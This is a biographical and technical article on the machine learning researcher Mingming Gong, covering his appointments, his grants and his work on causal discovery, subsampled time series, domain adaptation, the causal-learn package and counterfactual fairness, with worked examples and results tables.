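# Mingming Gong: career and research in causal machine learning

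## Education, appointments and field of research

Mingming Gong is a machine learning researcher at the University of Melbourne, where he is Associate Professor in Statistics (Data Sciences) in the School of Mathematics and Statistics. He also has an affiliated post at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Much of his work is about how computers can infer cause and effect from data, and how that knowledge helps prediction systems keep working when conditions change. He also works on computer vision. His University of Melbourne staff directory entry, *A/Prof Mingming Gong*, lists 215 scholarly works, and several of the newest are about detecting objects in three dimensions.

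### Causal discovery and domain adaptation

Machine learning mostly exploits associations. If abnormal red blood cells tend to occur with a disease, a program can learn to predict the disease from a blood test without any account of why they are linked. But an association is not enough to predict the effect of an action. In *Bridging Causality and Learning* (2020), a short overview of his research, Gong mentions epidemiologists who ask whether life expectancy would change if they advised people to eat differently. They can't tell from an association between diet and lifespan, because richer people may eat better and also live longer for reasons unrelated to food, in which case the advice would achieve little.

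The standard remedy is a randomized controlled experiment, in which researchers assign the diets at random. Such experiments are usually expensive and sometimes impossible, as Gong points out in his doctoral thesis, *Causal and causally-inspired learning* (2017). For example, researchers could not realistically control what thousands of people eat for forty years. They more often have observational data, which are recorded without any experimental intervention. Causal discovery means inferring which variables cause which from data, usually observational. The result is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

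Data can help show which arrows belong in a causal graph because different graphs imply different statistical patterns. Suppose a survey covers income, diet and lifespan. If income affects both diet and lifespan, and diet has no effect on lifespan, then diet and lifespan should be unrelated among people with the same income. If they are still associated within each income group, the graph is missing something, perhaps an arrow from diet to lifespan or a factor the survey left out. One family of algorithms runs many tests of this sort. Another treats the task as model selection, scoring candidate graphs by how well they explain the data and searching for the best one.

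Sometimes no amount of data can show which of two variables affects the other. Suppose we measure only diet and body weight, where the influence could run either way, and that their relation is a straight line and everything follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance) then fix the whole joint distribution, and a model in which diet affects weight can match all five just as well as one in which weight affects diet. Even a survey of everyone on Earth couldn't show which model is right. The direction of influence is therefore not identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would not determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. In much of his early work, Gong looks for assumptions that make causal relations identifiable, and the assumption that noise is *not* Gaussian is a useful one.

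The other half of the field deals with programs that fail because the data they have to work on does not resemble the data they learned from. Domain adaptation is the use of labelled data from one distribution (the source domain) to predict in another (the target domain), where labels are scarce or absent. For example, a school might want to use a spam filter trained on thousands of messages that a law firm's staff have marked as spam or genuine, though nobody at the school has marked any. Suppose half of the firm's mail is spam, against 5% of the school's, and the phrase "limited offer" occurs in 40% of spam and 2% of genuine mail at both places. A message containing the phrase then has about a 95% probability of being spam at the firm, but only about 51% at the school, so a filter that kept to the firm's odds would throw away a lot of the school's genuine mail.

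Gong approaches this as a causal problem. In the 2020 overview he starts from a postulate: the distribution of a cause, and the distribution of its effect given the cause, change independently of each other. With spam, the sender's purpose comes first and the wording follows from it. The label is therefore the cause, and the joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(label, words) = P(label) × P(words | label)

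If only the first factor differs between the firm and the school, the school can recover it without labels. It finds the phrase in 3.9% of its own mail and solves 0.40*s* + 0.02(1 − *s*) = 0.039 for the share of spam, *s*, which comes to 5%. If the school's spammers also used different wording, this equation would give the wrong answer, and the school would need a further assumption about how wording can change. For larger problems, Gong's method draws a causal graph over the label and all the features, with extra nodes attached to the parts that may differ between domains. The parts without such a node can carry over unchanged.

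### Training in China, Germany, Australia and the United States

Gong earned a bachelor's degree in electronic information science and technology at Nanjing University, then a master's in communications and information systems at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. The subjects come from the degree list in MBZUAI's staff biography, *Mingming Gong*, although the prose of that biography places the master's at Nanjing. A bepress repository biography, *About Mingming Gong*, also places it there, but in almost the same words, so it is hardly independent evidence. Gong's own website agrees with the degree list that the master's was at Huazhong, which should settle the question. It is unclear which university awarded the "research excellence scholarship" that both biographies associate with his master's years.

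From March to October 2013, he was a research intern in Bernhard Schölkopf's laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. Gong and Schölkopf co-authored papers in 2015, 2016 and 2017.

Gong completed a doctorate in information technology at the University of Technology Sydney on a chancellor's scholarship, with Dacheng Tao as supervisor and Kun Zhang as co-supervisor. The 2017 thesis covers domain adaptation and causal relations in time series. Zhang worked with Gong on both subjects from early on, and a 2015 paper by Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf took "a causal view" of domain adaptation, in the words of its title.

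Gong next held a joint postdoctoral fellowship in Pittsburgh, working with Kayhan Batmanghelich at the University of Pittsburgh and again with Zhang at Carnegie Mellon University. Gong's first prizes came in these years, for work in computer vision. In *Awards & honours*, Gong lists first place in the 2018 Robust Vision Challenge at CVPR, one of the main conferences in that field, for work on depth estimation, which means judging from an image how far each point lies from the camera. A paper on translating images from one domain to another without matched examples was a finalist for best paper at CVPR in 2019.

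### The University of Melbourne

Gong had joined Melbourne as a Lecturer, roughly an assistant professor in American terms, by 5 December 2019, when he gave a talk at BICMR, a mathematics centre in Beijing. BICMR's notice for the talk, *Causal Discovery and Transfer Learning* (2019), gives his title as Lecturer. He probably started the job after 6 December 2018, when, according to his *Academic Talks*, he gave a seminar at Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics. He seems to have been visiting then, possibly as a job candidate, because the seminar had the same title as talks he had given that year at the Stevens Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, and four days later he was speaking at a workshop in Seattle.

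In 2020 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence chose Gong for its early-career spotlight, for which he wrote the overview with the epidemiologists. That December the Australian Research Council, the main federal funder of research outside medicine, approved a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DE210101624) worth A$410,775. The University of Melbourne's *DECRA funding awarded to MCDS Investigator* names Gong as the holder. The project was on causal discovery from unstructured data such as images, text files and sensor readings. Causal discovery ordinarily starts from a table of meaningful variables, such as income or diet, but with a photograph a program must first find the variables in the pixels before it can look for causal links between them. The grant was due to finish at the end of 2023, but after four variations its term became February 2021 to May 2024,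 according to the Australian Research Council's *Causal Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2020).

Melbourne promoted Gong to Senior Lecturer in August 2022. That December he received the Australasian Artificial Intelligence Emerging Research Contribution Award from the Australian Computer Society. He also received a young-faculty research grant that year from the China Computer Federation and the technology company Tencent.

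His second large Australian grant applies the ideas about changing data to federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train one model together while each keeps its own data. This helps protect privacy, but the data usually differ between participants, so each phone or hospital is in effect a separate domain, and some have no labels. The project uses causal knowledge to handle both problems. The Australian Research Council approved A$506,145 for 2024 to 2026, according to its *Causal Knowledge-Empowered Adaptive Federated Learning* (2023). Gong is the first investigator listed in the University of Melbourne's *Causal Knowledge-Empowered Adaptive Federated Learning*, ahead of Howard Bondell, Rajkumar Buyya and, again, Kun Zhang. Smaller research contracts have followed, for generating three-dimensional models from text descriptions (2025) and for analysing images of melanoma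 (2026).

The date of Gong's promotion to Associate Professor is harder to establish, and the university's own listings conflict on whether it happened. In June 2026 his individual profile at the School, the University of Melbourne's *Dr Mingming GONG*, listed him as Senior Lecturer, while the School's staff list, the University of Melbourne's *People*, listed him as Associate Professor. The university-wide directory also listed him as Associate Professor in December 2026. His personal site still says Senior Lecturer, but its news stops in January 2024. The profile and the personal site are probably out of date, since universities fail to update a title far more often than they list a higher one by mistake. The School's research-group page, the University of Melbourne's *Data Science*, gave his title as Senior Lecturer in May 2024, which places the promotion between then and June 2026. It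 may have come earlier, because the School left his profile uncorrected for so long that the May 2024 page could also have been out of date.

At Melbourne, Gong co-founded and co-directs two groups. The Causal Learning & Reasoning Group is closer to his own research. The founders of the Melbourne Deep Learning Group wanted it to do research and also to teach, through an online discussion forum, public office hours and short "bootcamps" for students and other people in the city. Aoqi Zuo, one of Gong's doctoral students in the causal group, began in February 2021, advised by Gong and Susan Wei, a co-author of the 2020 paper on singular learning theory.

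Zuo came to the doctorate through Melbourne's master's programme, which has regularly supplied doctoral students. In *Research Group*, Gong lists 29 master's students who finished between 2020 and 2024, many of whom he supervised jointly with colleagues. Seven went on to a PhD at Melbourne and four to doctorates elsewhere. Others joined banks, trading firms and technology companies. Their projects covered both halves of his research, with one student writing on the assumptions behind domain adaptation and another on an algorithm for causal discovery.

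Gong has been an area chair at the main machine learning conferences, overseeing the review of a batch of submissions, and he sits on the editorial board of the *Machine Learning* journal. He was program co-chair of the Australasian Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Melbourne in November 2024, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists him as first editor of the proceedings.

### The affiliated post at MBZUAI

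Gong is also Affiliated Associate Professor of Machine Learning at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, a post he holds alongside his Melbourne job. Its clearest practical consequence is that he can take research students at both universities. MBZUAI distinguishes affiliated professorships from regular and visiting ones, and its faculty list, *Machine Learning Research Department*, had five affiliated members in August 2026, including Gong.

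Gong's appointment at MBZUAI probably dates from between July 2022 and April 2024. When he gave an online talk for the university on 5 July 2022, the organisers introduced him in MBZUAI's *Bridging Causality and Machine Learning* (2022) as a lecturer at Melbourne and mentioned no tie to MBZUAI. His website listed the affiliation by April 2024. The staff biography suggests a date early in that range, because it reflects his August 2022 promotion to Senior Lecturer but its selection of papers includes none later than 2022. Kun Zhang, his former co-supervisor, chairs the department.

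## Doctoral research in Sydney on time series and changing data

Gong's thesis, *Causal and causally-inspired learning*, deals with two situations in which a standard method goes wrong. In one, a process is recorded less often than its causes act. In the other, the data come from domains that differ, a mismatch that domain adaptation tries to correct. Gong and his co-authors presented a paper on each at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in 2015 and 2016. In both, they look for assumptions under which the available data still determine the answer.

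### Subsampled time series

Time series ought to make causal discovery easier, because an effect can't come before its cause. The usual tool is Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. One series Granger-causes another if its past and present values help to predict the other's future, and nothing else supplies the same information. Rainfall Granger-causes the level of a river, for example, if a forecaster who already knows the river's past levels can still improve the forecast by looking at the rain. Analysts mostly test for this with a linear model, the vector autoregression:

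xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here xₜ lists the values of all the series at time t, and eₜ is random noise, independent between series and over time. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix A is the effect of series j on series i one step later, so a zero means no direct effect.

The model assumes that measurements come as fast as the causes act. Often they don't. Governments publish many economic figures monthly or quarterly, although the influences between them may take only a week or two. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data*, studied what happens when only every k-th observation survives. Substituting the model into itself gives

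xₜ = Aᵏ xₜ₋ₖ + (eₜ + A eₜ₋₁ + … + Aᵏ⁻¹ eₜ₋ₖ₊₁)

An analyst who fits the standard model to the surviving observations therefore estimates Aᵏ instead of A, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

The paper's example has two series, and A has rows (0.8, 0.5) and (0, −0.8), so series 2 affects series 1 with strength 0.5. If the analyst has only every second observation, the estimate is A², which has rows (0.64, 0) and (0, 0.64) and no longer shows this influence. Over two steps, series 2 affects series 1 in two ways that cancel. In the first, series 2 acts on series 1 straight away, and series 1 then carries 0.8 of the change forward, which contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In the second, series 2 acts first on itself, which reverses the sign, and then on series 1, which contributes −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4.

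The influence still affects the noise. Tank, Fox and Shojaie (2017) calculate in *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* that if the original noise has variance 1 in each series, the noise in the subsampled series has a covariance of −0.4. The analyst would see a simultaneous link and no delayed one, the reverse of the truth. Some econometricians and neuroscientists add "instantaneous effects" to the model to account for such links. But Gong and colleagues prove that with non-Gaussian noise, this extended model doesn't fit subsampled data either, unless the series have no effect on each other.

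### Why non-Gaussian noise helps

If the noise is Gaussian, subsampled data usually isn't enough to identify A. Suppose the matrix in the example is replaced by one with rows (0.8, 0) and (−0.434, −0.8), so that series 1 affects series 2 instead of the reverse, and the two noise variances are 1.152 and 0.868. The new matrix also squares to 0.64 times the identity, and the accumulated noise has the same variances and the same covariance of −0.4. Because variances and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the two models produce statistically identical subsampled data, even though their effects run in opposite directions.

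In the example, the noise in each remaining observation is the sum of four independent shocks, two from the current step and two from the skipped one. Each shock moves the pair of series in its own direction. The skipped shock to series 2, for instance, moves them along (0.5, −0.8), the second column of A. If the shocks are non-Gaussian, usually tiny but occasionally large, a scatter plot of the noise has points spread out along these directions. Gaussian shocks instead produce an ellipse, which could have come from many different sets of directions.

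The identifiability proof goes in four steps:

1. Regression on the subsampled data gives Aᵏ. Subtracting its predictions leaves the accumulated noise.
2. This noise is the matrix L = [I, A, A², …, Aᵏ⁻¹] multiplied by a list of independent shocks. A theorem from the 1970s implies that if all the shocks are non-Gaussian, the distribution of the noise determines the columns of L, apart from their order and scale.
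3. Each series must have noise of a different shape from the others, even after rescaling. Shocks of the same shape then belong to the same series.
4. In a stable system the effects of a shock fade, so a shorter column belongs to an older shock. This puts the columns in order. The first block of L is the identity matrix, which fixes the scale, and the second block is A.

The theorem also needs some technical conditions on the noise distributions, and even then the signs of the effects can remain ambiguous. Symmetric noise has the same distribution when its sign is reversed, so the data may not show whether to reverse the signs in a whole column of A, which contains all the effects of one series, including its effect on itself. Asymmetric noise removes the ambiguity, as does the assumption that every series affects itself positively, which Gong and colleagues consider usual in neuroscience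 and economics. Without either, A is still unique for odd k if it is invertible, has no zeros on its diagonal and links all the series into one connected graph. For even k, both A and −A remain possible, as in the two-series example if the noise is symmetric.

The fourth step has a gap. The paper defines stability by the eigenvalues of A, which must all be smaller than 1 in absolute value. This guarantees that shocks eventually fade, but they can grow for a step or two first, and the example matrix can stretch a vector by about 9%. Tank and colleagues restate the theorem with a stricter condition, on the singular values of A, which rules out this growth. The gap doesn't affect the example, because the columns for its skipped shocks have lengths of 0.8 and 0.94, both below 1.

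### Estimates from simulated and real data

To estimate A from a finite sample, Gong and colleagues represent each noise distribution as a mixture of Gaussians and offer two algorithms. The first, expectation-maximization, alternates between inferring the hidden shocks from the current estimate of A and using them to improve that estimate. It must consider every combination of mixture components, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. With ten series, two components each and k = 3, there are 2³⁰, over a billion, for every observation. The second algorithm, a mean-field approximation, treats the hidden quantities as independent of one another when it infers them. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of series times k, but it loses some accuracy.

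The simulations used two series, with 20 repetitions of each setting. These are the mean squared errors in A with 300 surviving observations:

| Method | Heavy-tailed noise, k = 2 | Heavy-tailed noise, k = 3 | Two-peaked noise, k = 2 | Two-peaked noise, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation-maximization | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.0024 | 0.0053 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.0026 | 0.0052 | 0.0033 | 0.0062 |
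| Same model with Gaussian noise | 0.0072 | 0.0087 | 0.0077 | 0.0081 |
| Stram–Wei interpolation | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.087 | 0.086 |
| Boot–Feibes–Lisman interpolation | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The two interpolation methods, which fill in the missing observations first, are weak baselines. The true entries of A were drawn uniformly from between −0.5 and 0.5, so guessing zero for every entry would give an error of about 0.083, lower than either method's. The Gaussian model is a fairer comparison. Compared with it, expectation-maximization cuts the error by a factor of 22 in the easiest setting but only by about a third in the hardest.

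The theorem also assumes that k is known. In practice, the authors tried several values and chose among them by cross-validation, which scores each model on data held out from fitting. This method found the right k in all 50 simulated series.

Real data gave less decisive results. For hourly temperatures in a house, the score for the outdoor temperature's influence on the living room peaked at k = 4, which would mean that it acts over about 15 minutes. But the score at k = 5, the largest value tried, was only 0.008 lower. For the kitchen, the score was still rising at k = 5, and the authors suggest that the process there is practically continuous.

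In daily records of temperature and ozone, the method selected k = 2 and estimated an effect of 0.137 in the direction the authors considered correct and 0.009 in the other. They describe ozone as the cause, which is odd because warm, sunny weather helps ozone form near the ground. They may have swapped the labels.

In *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series* (2017), Gong, Zhang and colleagues extended the theory to data in which each value is the average or sum of k time steps, such as quarterly output figures. They proved that non-Gaussian noise makes A identifiable here too, under similar conditions and if k is known. When k is very large, the averages lose their time order. If the series have no feedback loops, the data still show which series affect which, but not how strongly each affects itself.

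All of this assumes that effects are linear and that no unrecorded series drives several of the recorded ones. Later researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions, usually with drawbacks. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, need neither linearity nor a known k. Their program searches for every causal graph that could have produced the subsampled pattern, and in tests with sparse graphs and k = 2 it handled 65 variables within an hour. But it may return many graphs, doesn't estimate the strength of any effect, and still assumes there are no hidden common causes. Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming*, apply a similar approach to brain imaging, where scanners record more slowly than neurons act, and also give experts a set of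 possible graphs.

Tank and colleagues kept the linear model but allowed correlated noise and series measured at different rates. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, dropped the linear assumption. They recover a single graph from nonlinear data, and their algorithm can be adapted to an unknown k. They use the next recorded value of a series as a stand-in for an unrecorded one, which works only if every series affects its own future. Reiter (2026), in *P-stationary structural equation modeling*, returns to linear effects but lets them vary periodically, for example with the seasons, and works out which effects can still be computed when observations are missing in more complicated patterns.

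The assumption of linearity may be hard to drop for averaged data. The central result of *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) is that summing or averaging measurements across many cells is guaranteed to preserve causal relations only if they are linear, apart from an added constant. Pooling cells loses the same kind of information as averaging a time series.

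### Domain adaptation when labels cause features

In the second half of the thesis, Gong assumes a causal direction and examines what it allows a program to learn from unlabelled data. If the features X cause the label Y, the process that generates X is unrelated to how Y depends on X, so unlabelled examples from the target domain can't show whether that dependence has changed. If Y causes X, a change in either P(Y) or P(X|Y) will generally alter the distribution of X, which the program can observe without labels. Y causes X in diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms, and also in image recognition. Stojanov, Gong and colleagues point out that a change in how common each object is doesn't alter how an object produces an image, but a change in lighting or viewpoint does.

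In *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015) distinguish four cases. If X causes Y and only P(X) changes, the source domain's rule for predicting Y still holds. If the rule varies between domains, the best available guess is the average of the rules from several sources. If Y causes X and only P(Y) changes, the program can re-estimate the share of each label, as with the spam at the school.

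The hardest case is when Y causes X and both P(Y) and P(X|Y) change. Here the authors assume that, for each label, the target's P(X|Y) is a weighted mixture of the source domains' versions. With satellite images, for instance, pictures of dry and wet ground might together represent a region of medium dampness. They choose the weights so that the mixture reproduces the distribution of features in the target domain. If the labels' distributions are sufficiently distinct (a linear independence condition), this recovers the target's P(X|Y) and P(Y).

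With a single source domain there is nothing to mix. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, instead look for combinations of the features, or components, whose distribution given the label is the same in both domains. In a constructed example with one yes-or-no feature, such a component reveals the target's label shares in the same way as the spam phrase did. Suppose that P(X=1|Y=1) = 0.9 and P(X=1|Y=0) = 0.2 in both domains, that the labels are evenly split in the source domain, and that 69% of the unlabelled target examples have the feature. Then the share of target examples with Y = 1, *p*, satisfies

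0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.69

so *p* is 0.7.

But the 69% has other explanations. For example, the labels could still be evenly split and the feature could have become more common under both, at 98% and 40%, which average to 69%. Without target labels, the program can't tell which explanation is right, so the theory has to rule out this case by assumption.

For the general problem, the method chooses a matrix W, which turns the features into a few components WᵀX, together with a new set of label shares, P_new(Y). It aims for

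Σ P_source(WᵀX | y) P_new(y) = P_target(WᵀX)

where the sum runs over the labels y. The left side is the source data with its labels reweighted, and the right side needs no labels. To compare the two sides, the authors use the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only if the distributions are identical.

By Theorem 1, if the two sides match, the components have the same distribution given the label in both domains, and P_new(Y) is the target's true P(Y). The theorem requires the distributions of the components under the different labels to be linearly independent, which for two labels just means that they differ. It also requires that the changes under different labels cannot cancel. Formally, for any weighted combination of the source and target distributions for each label, the nonzero combinations must be linearly independent across labels. The rival explanation of the 69%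 violates this second condition, because the change moves probability from "absent" to "present" under both labels.

The authors argue that such coordinated changes are rare when Y causes X. This is plausible, especially with many continuous features, but nobody could confirm it in a given case without target labels. They also expect few components to stay exactly fixed in practice, so the fuller version of the method lets each component shift and stretch by a different amount for each label and penalizes large changes.

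### Experiments with photographs and WiFi signals

The main competing method, domain invariant projection, finds components whose overall distribution is the same in both domains, without using labels. A small simulation in the 2016 paper shows how this can fail. The share of one class rises from 50% to 80% between domains. The first feature keeps its distribution within each class, while the second shifts within one class. Domain invariant projection selects the second feature, with a squared discrepancy of 0.024 against 0.077 for the first, because the change in class shares has altered the first feature's overall distribution. The new method corrects for the shares and selects the first feature, with 0.0002 against 0.064 for the second. In a larger simulation, domain invariant projection did slightly better when the shares had barely changed, because estimating them adds some error to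 the new method.

The gain was modest on real photographs from the Office-Caltech collection, which has ten kinds of object in four domains, including pictures from Amazon's website and from a webcam. Over nine transfers between domains, the fuller version of the method averaged 55.9% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for a classifier with no adaptation, 53.9% for domain invariant projection, and 54.6% for a refinement of that projection method.

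The WiFi experiment had larger gains. The task was to locate a device in a hallway from the strength of the signals it received, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within three metres of the true location. When the training and test data came from different devices, accuracy without adaptation was 60%, 49% and 48% in three hallways. The new method raised it to 87%, 88% and 82%, compared with 84%, 79% and 81% for the best rival in each hallway. When the data came from different time periods, the new method did about as well as an existing method called surrogate kernels.

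One of the three ICML referees counted the method as best in 11 of 15 comparisons, but worried that the authors had tuned settings on the target domain for the WiFi task. According to the published paper, they did use a very small part of the test data for this, which a user with no target labels couldn't do. Another referee wanted features from deep networks, by then the standard for images. Two asked how much the label shares changed in the real data. The authors answered in the paper that the shares changed only slightly in both the photographs and the WiFi signals, and that most of the improvement came from allowing components to shift and stretch. These datasets therefore hardly tested the correction for label shares.

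Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, credit the 2016 paper as one of two that first assumed such components exist. They use several labelled source domains, where a program can check directly which components keep the same distribution given the label, and they prove limits on the error in the target domain. They also use these components to detect a worse failure, in which methods that ignore labels can rely on a feature whose relation to the label reverses between domains. However, requiring components to stay fixed across all domains can discard useful features.

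Gong has since worked on the other assumptions. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020) use several source domains to learn which parts of the distribution change, instead of assuming it. The 2016 method takes the causal direction as given, and a 2025 paper Gong co-authored, "A Robust Method to Discover Causal or Anticausal Relation", is about discovering that direction (listed in ML Anthology's *Gong, Mingming*).

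## Causal machine learning in Pittsburgh and Melbourne

On his website, Gong says he studies two levels of generative models. A first-level model learns the distribution of some data and can produce similar examples. A second-level model also represents which variables cause which, so a user can change one variable and see what happens to the others. With hospital data, for example, a first-level model could generate realistic patient records, and a second-level model should also predict what would happen if doctors halved a dose.

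In the abstract for his 2022 talk at MBZUAI, Gong argues that causality and machine learning can help each other. Machine learning can search for causal structure where experiments are too expensive. Causal structure shows how a distribution can change, which helps programs predict under new conditions. He has worked on both problems since his doctorate.

### Generating data for a new domain

Gong's 2016 method for domain adaptation let components of the data shift and stretch between domains, but real changes can be more complicated. During the Pittsburgh fellowship, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks*, tried a more flexible model:

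X = g(Y, E; θ)

Y is the label, E is random noise and X is the features. All domains share the neural network g, while θ is a short list of numbers that differs between domains. For photographs, θ might represent lighting. Training adjusts g and θ until the generated data resemble the real data. The comparison uses features and labels together in the source domains, but only features in the target domain. The program can then generate labelled examples for the target domain and train an ordinary classifier on them.

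More complicated changes take more domains to learn. In a simple case, where the average of the features depends linearly on θ, the proof that the model recovers a θ of *d* numbers requires at least *d* + 1 source domains. The model can also fail to interpolate between domains that differ too much. After training on upright handwritten digits and digits rotated by 45°, it could produce digits at angles in between. When the second set was rotated by 90°, it reproduced both sets, but its intermediate images were not rotated digits.

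One network for dozens of features is hard to fit, so the causal version gives each feature its own small network, which takes that feature's direct causes, some noise and a separate θ. This version relies on the assumption that causal mechanisms change independently, so the program can learn each one separately. The program can also ignore any feature outside the label's Markov blanket, which consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects, because the remaining features add nothing to the prediction once these are known.

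The authors tested this on the WiFi location task from the 2016 paper, with signals from three time periods. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Transfer | No causal graph | Causal graph | 2016 method | Surrogate kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 to 2 | 86.3 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 90.4 |
| Period 1 to 3 | 83.9 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Period 2 to 3 | 82.7 | 89.0 | 87.9 | 85.8 |

The causal graph added between 5 and 9 percentage points. But the causal version beat the older methods on only two of the three transfers, each time by little more than a point, so the paper's claim that it outperforms previous methods is too strong.

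Its main limitation is that it needs meaningful variables with the same causal graph in every domain. The paper doesn't apply it to images, because looking for causal relations between pixels makes little sense. For transfers between different WiFi devices, the paper uses only the version without a graph, which did worse than the 2016 method in all three hallways.

### Adaptation as inference

After Gong moved to Melbourne, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, dealt with cases where nobody knows in advance which parts of the distribution change. Their program adds the domain's number to the data as an extra variable and runs independence tests. If a feature still depends on the domain whichever other variables the program holds fixed, the process that generates it must differ between domains, and it gets its own θ. The program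 then uses the unlabelled target data to work out which values of θ are plausible there, and averages its predictions over them:

P(y | target features) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | target features) dθ

This can give a useful answer even without identifiability. In one of the paper's examples, the label has variance θ₁ and the single feature is the label plus noise of variance θ₂. Unlabelled data reveal only the sum of the two variances, so if the sum is 3, θ₁ could be anything from 0 to 3. The example's prior distributions, which have means of 3 for θ₁ and 1.5 for θ₂, give an estimate of 2 for θ₁, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the prior, and two or three source domains provide little evidence about how much another domain might differ.

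The graph no longer has to be causal. Suppose patients choose between clinics according to how severe their symptoms are. The distribution of symptoms then differs between clinics, but the probability of disease given the symptoms stays the same. The useful graph for adaptation therefore has an arrow from symptoms to disease, even though the disease causes the symptoms. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a graph is much easier to learn than a causal one.

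In a version of the WiFi task with 19 possible locations and two labelled source periods, the method's accuracy was 71%, 85% and 83% for the three target periods. The best competing methods reached 47%, 49% and 44%, though the comparison left out the 2016 and 2018 methods. On digits with coloured backgrounds, accuracy was 89.9%, against 68.7% for the best competing method. The digit test used a hand-chosen graph and treated the whole image as one variable, so it is evidence for the generative network but not for the graph learning. The method is mainly for problems with at least two labelled source domains, and it is slow, taking about six hours on the WiFi data, which has 69 variables.

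### The causal-learn package

Programs for causal discovery have existed for about forty years, but the best-established one, Tetrad, is written in Java, and its main alternatives are in R. Many machine learning researchers prefer Python. They could call the older programs from Python, but they still had to install Java or R, and they needed to know those languages to modify a method. In November 2021, according to Gong's website, he and his collaborators released causal-learn, which is written entirely in Python. *Causal-learn* (Zheng, Huang et al., 2023) describes the package and was published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

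Gong is the fifth of nine authors. Some of his coauthors had helped to invent methods in the package. Peter Spirtes, for example, helped to invent the PC algorithm, and Shohei Shimizu helped to invent a method that uses non-Gaussian noise to find the direction of linear effects. The PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, either outright or among cases that share the same values of some other variables. It then works out the directions of as many of the remaining links as it can. A user can run the algorithm with one line of code, `pc(data)`.

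The paper presents software with about 15 search methods and reports no accuracy figures. Some methods allow for hidden common causes, and others for missing values or data from several domains. *A Guide to Bayesian Networks Software Packages for Structure and Parameter Learning* (2025) describes causal-learn as a translation and extension of Tetrad. The guide also lists a Java program with more than 30 algorithms, a wider choice than Python users have.

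One of the methods is Granger causality, which the paper includes as a statistical tool rather than a causal one, partly because of the sampling problem Gong studied in his doctorate. The paper does not include his own method for subsampled series.

The main limitation is that many of the methods can't determine the direction of every causal link. Suppose sex affects how long students study, and study time affects their grades. Sex and grades will then be unrelated among students who study equally long. But this would also be true if grades affected study time and study time affected sex, or if study time affected both sex and grades. The PC algorithm would therefore link the three variables in a chain without arrowheads. Users can seldom check the links it finds, because the true causal graph is rarely known for real data.

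### Fairness with an incomplete causal graph

An incomplete causal graph can still be enough to make counterfactually fair predictions. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's sex, race or other sensitive attribute been different. Deleting sex from the data doesn't guarantee this, because sex may still influence the prediction through another variable, such as study time. Using only variables that sex doesn't affect, directly or indirectly, does guarantee it, but earlier methods needed the full causal graph to find them.

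In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) use as much of the causal graph as they can infer from data and some background knowledge. Their algorithm sorts variables into those that the sensitive attribute definitely affects, those that it definitely doesn't, and those that are undetermined. Zuo's doctoral advisers, Gong and Susan Wei, are co-authors.

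The main theorem gives a test for whether a variable S definitely affects another variable T. The test uses the first variable after S on every route from S to T that could be a chain of causes and has no shortcuts. S definitely affects T if and only if the graph already has an arrow from S to one of these first variables, or two of them are not linked. In the second case, if both unlinked variables caused S, they would leave a recognizable pattern in the data, and the graph would already show their arrows into S. Because it doesn't, at least one of them must be an effect of S, and the influence continues from there to T.

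Using only the definitely unaffected variables can make predictions less accurate. In simulations with ten variables, the root mean squared error was 1.14, compared with 0.62 for a model that used all the variables. Adding the undetermined variables reduced the error only to 1.03, but kept average unfairness low, at 0.023 compared with 0.288 for the full model. Unfairness here is the difference between a person's prediction and the prediction for the same person with the sensitive attribute changed.

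Nothing remains undetermined if no other variable in the data can cause the sensitive attribute. This is a reasonable assumption for sex, since study time and grades can't change it. The first arrow in the example must then run from sex to study time. The second must run from study time to grades, because otherwise study time would have two unlinked causes. The authors prove that, under this assumption, they can select the fair variables as well as if they knew the whole graph.

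They applied this to the mathematics grades of 395 secondary school students. In the learned graph, sex affected study time, going out, and drinking on workdays and at weekends. A model that used every variable had an average unfairness of 0.761, and one that left out only sex still had 0.250. Leaving out the four affected variables as well reduced unfairness to zero, while the prediction error rose only from 3.49 to 3.51. Nobody can observe a student's grades under a different sex, so they had to simulate those grades from a causal model. If the learned graph is wrong, the predictions may be unfair even though the measured unfairness is zero.

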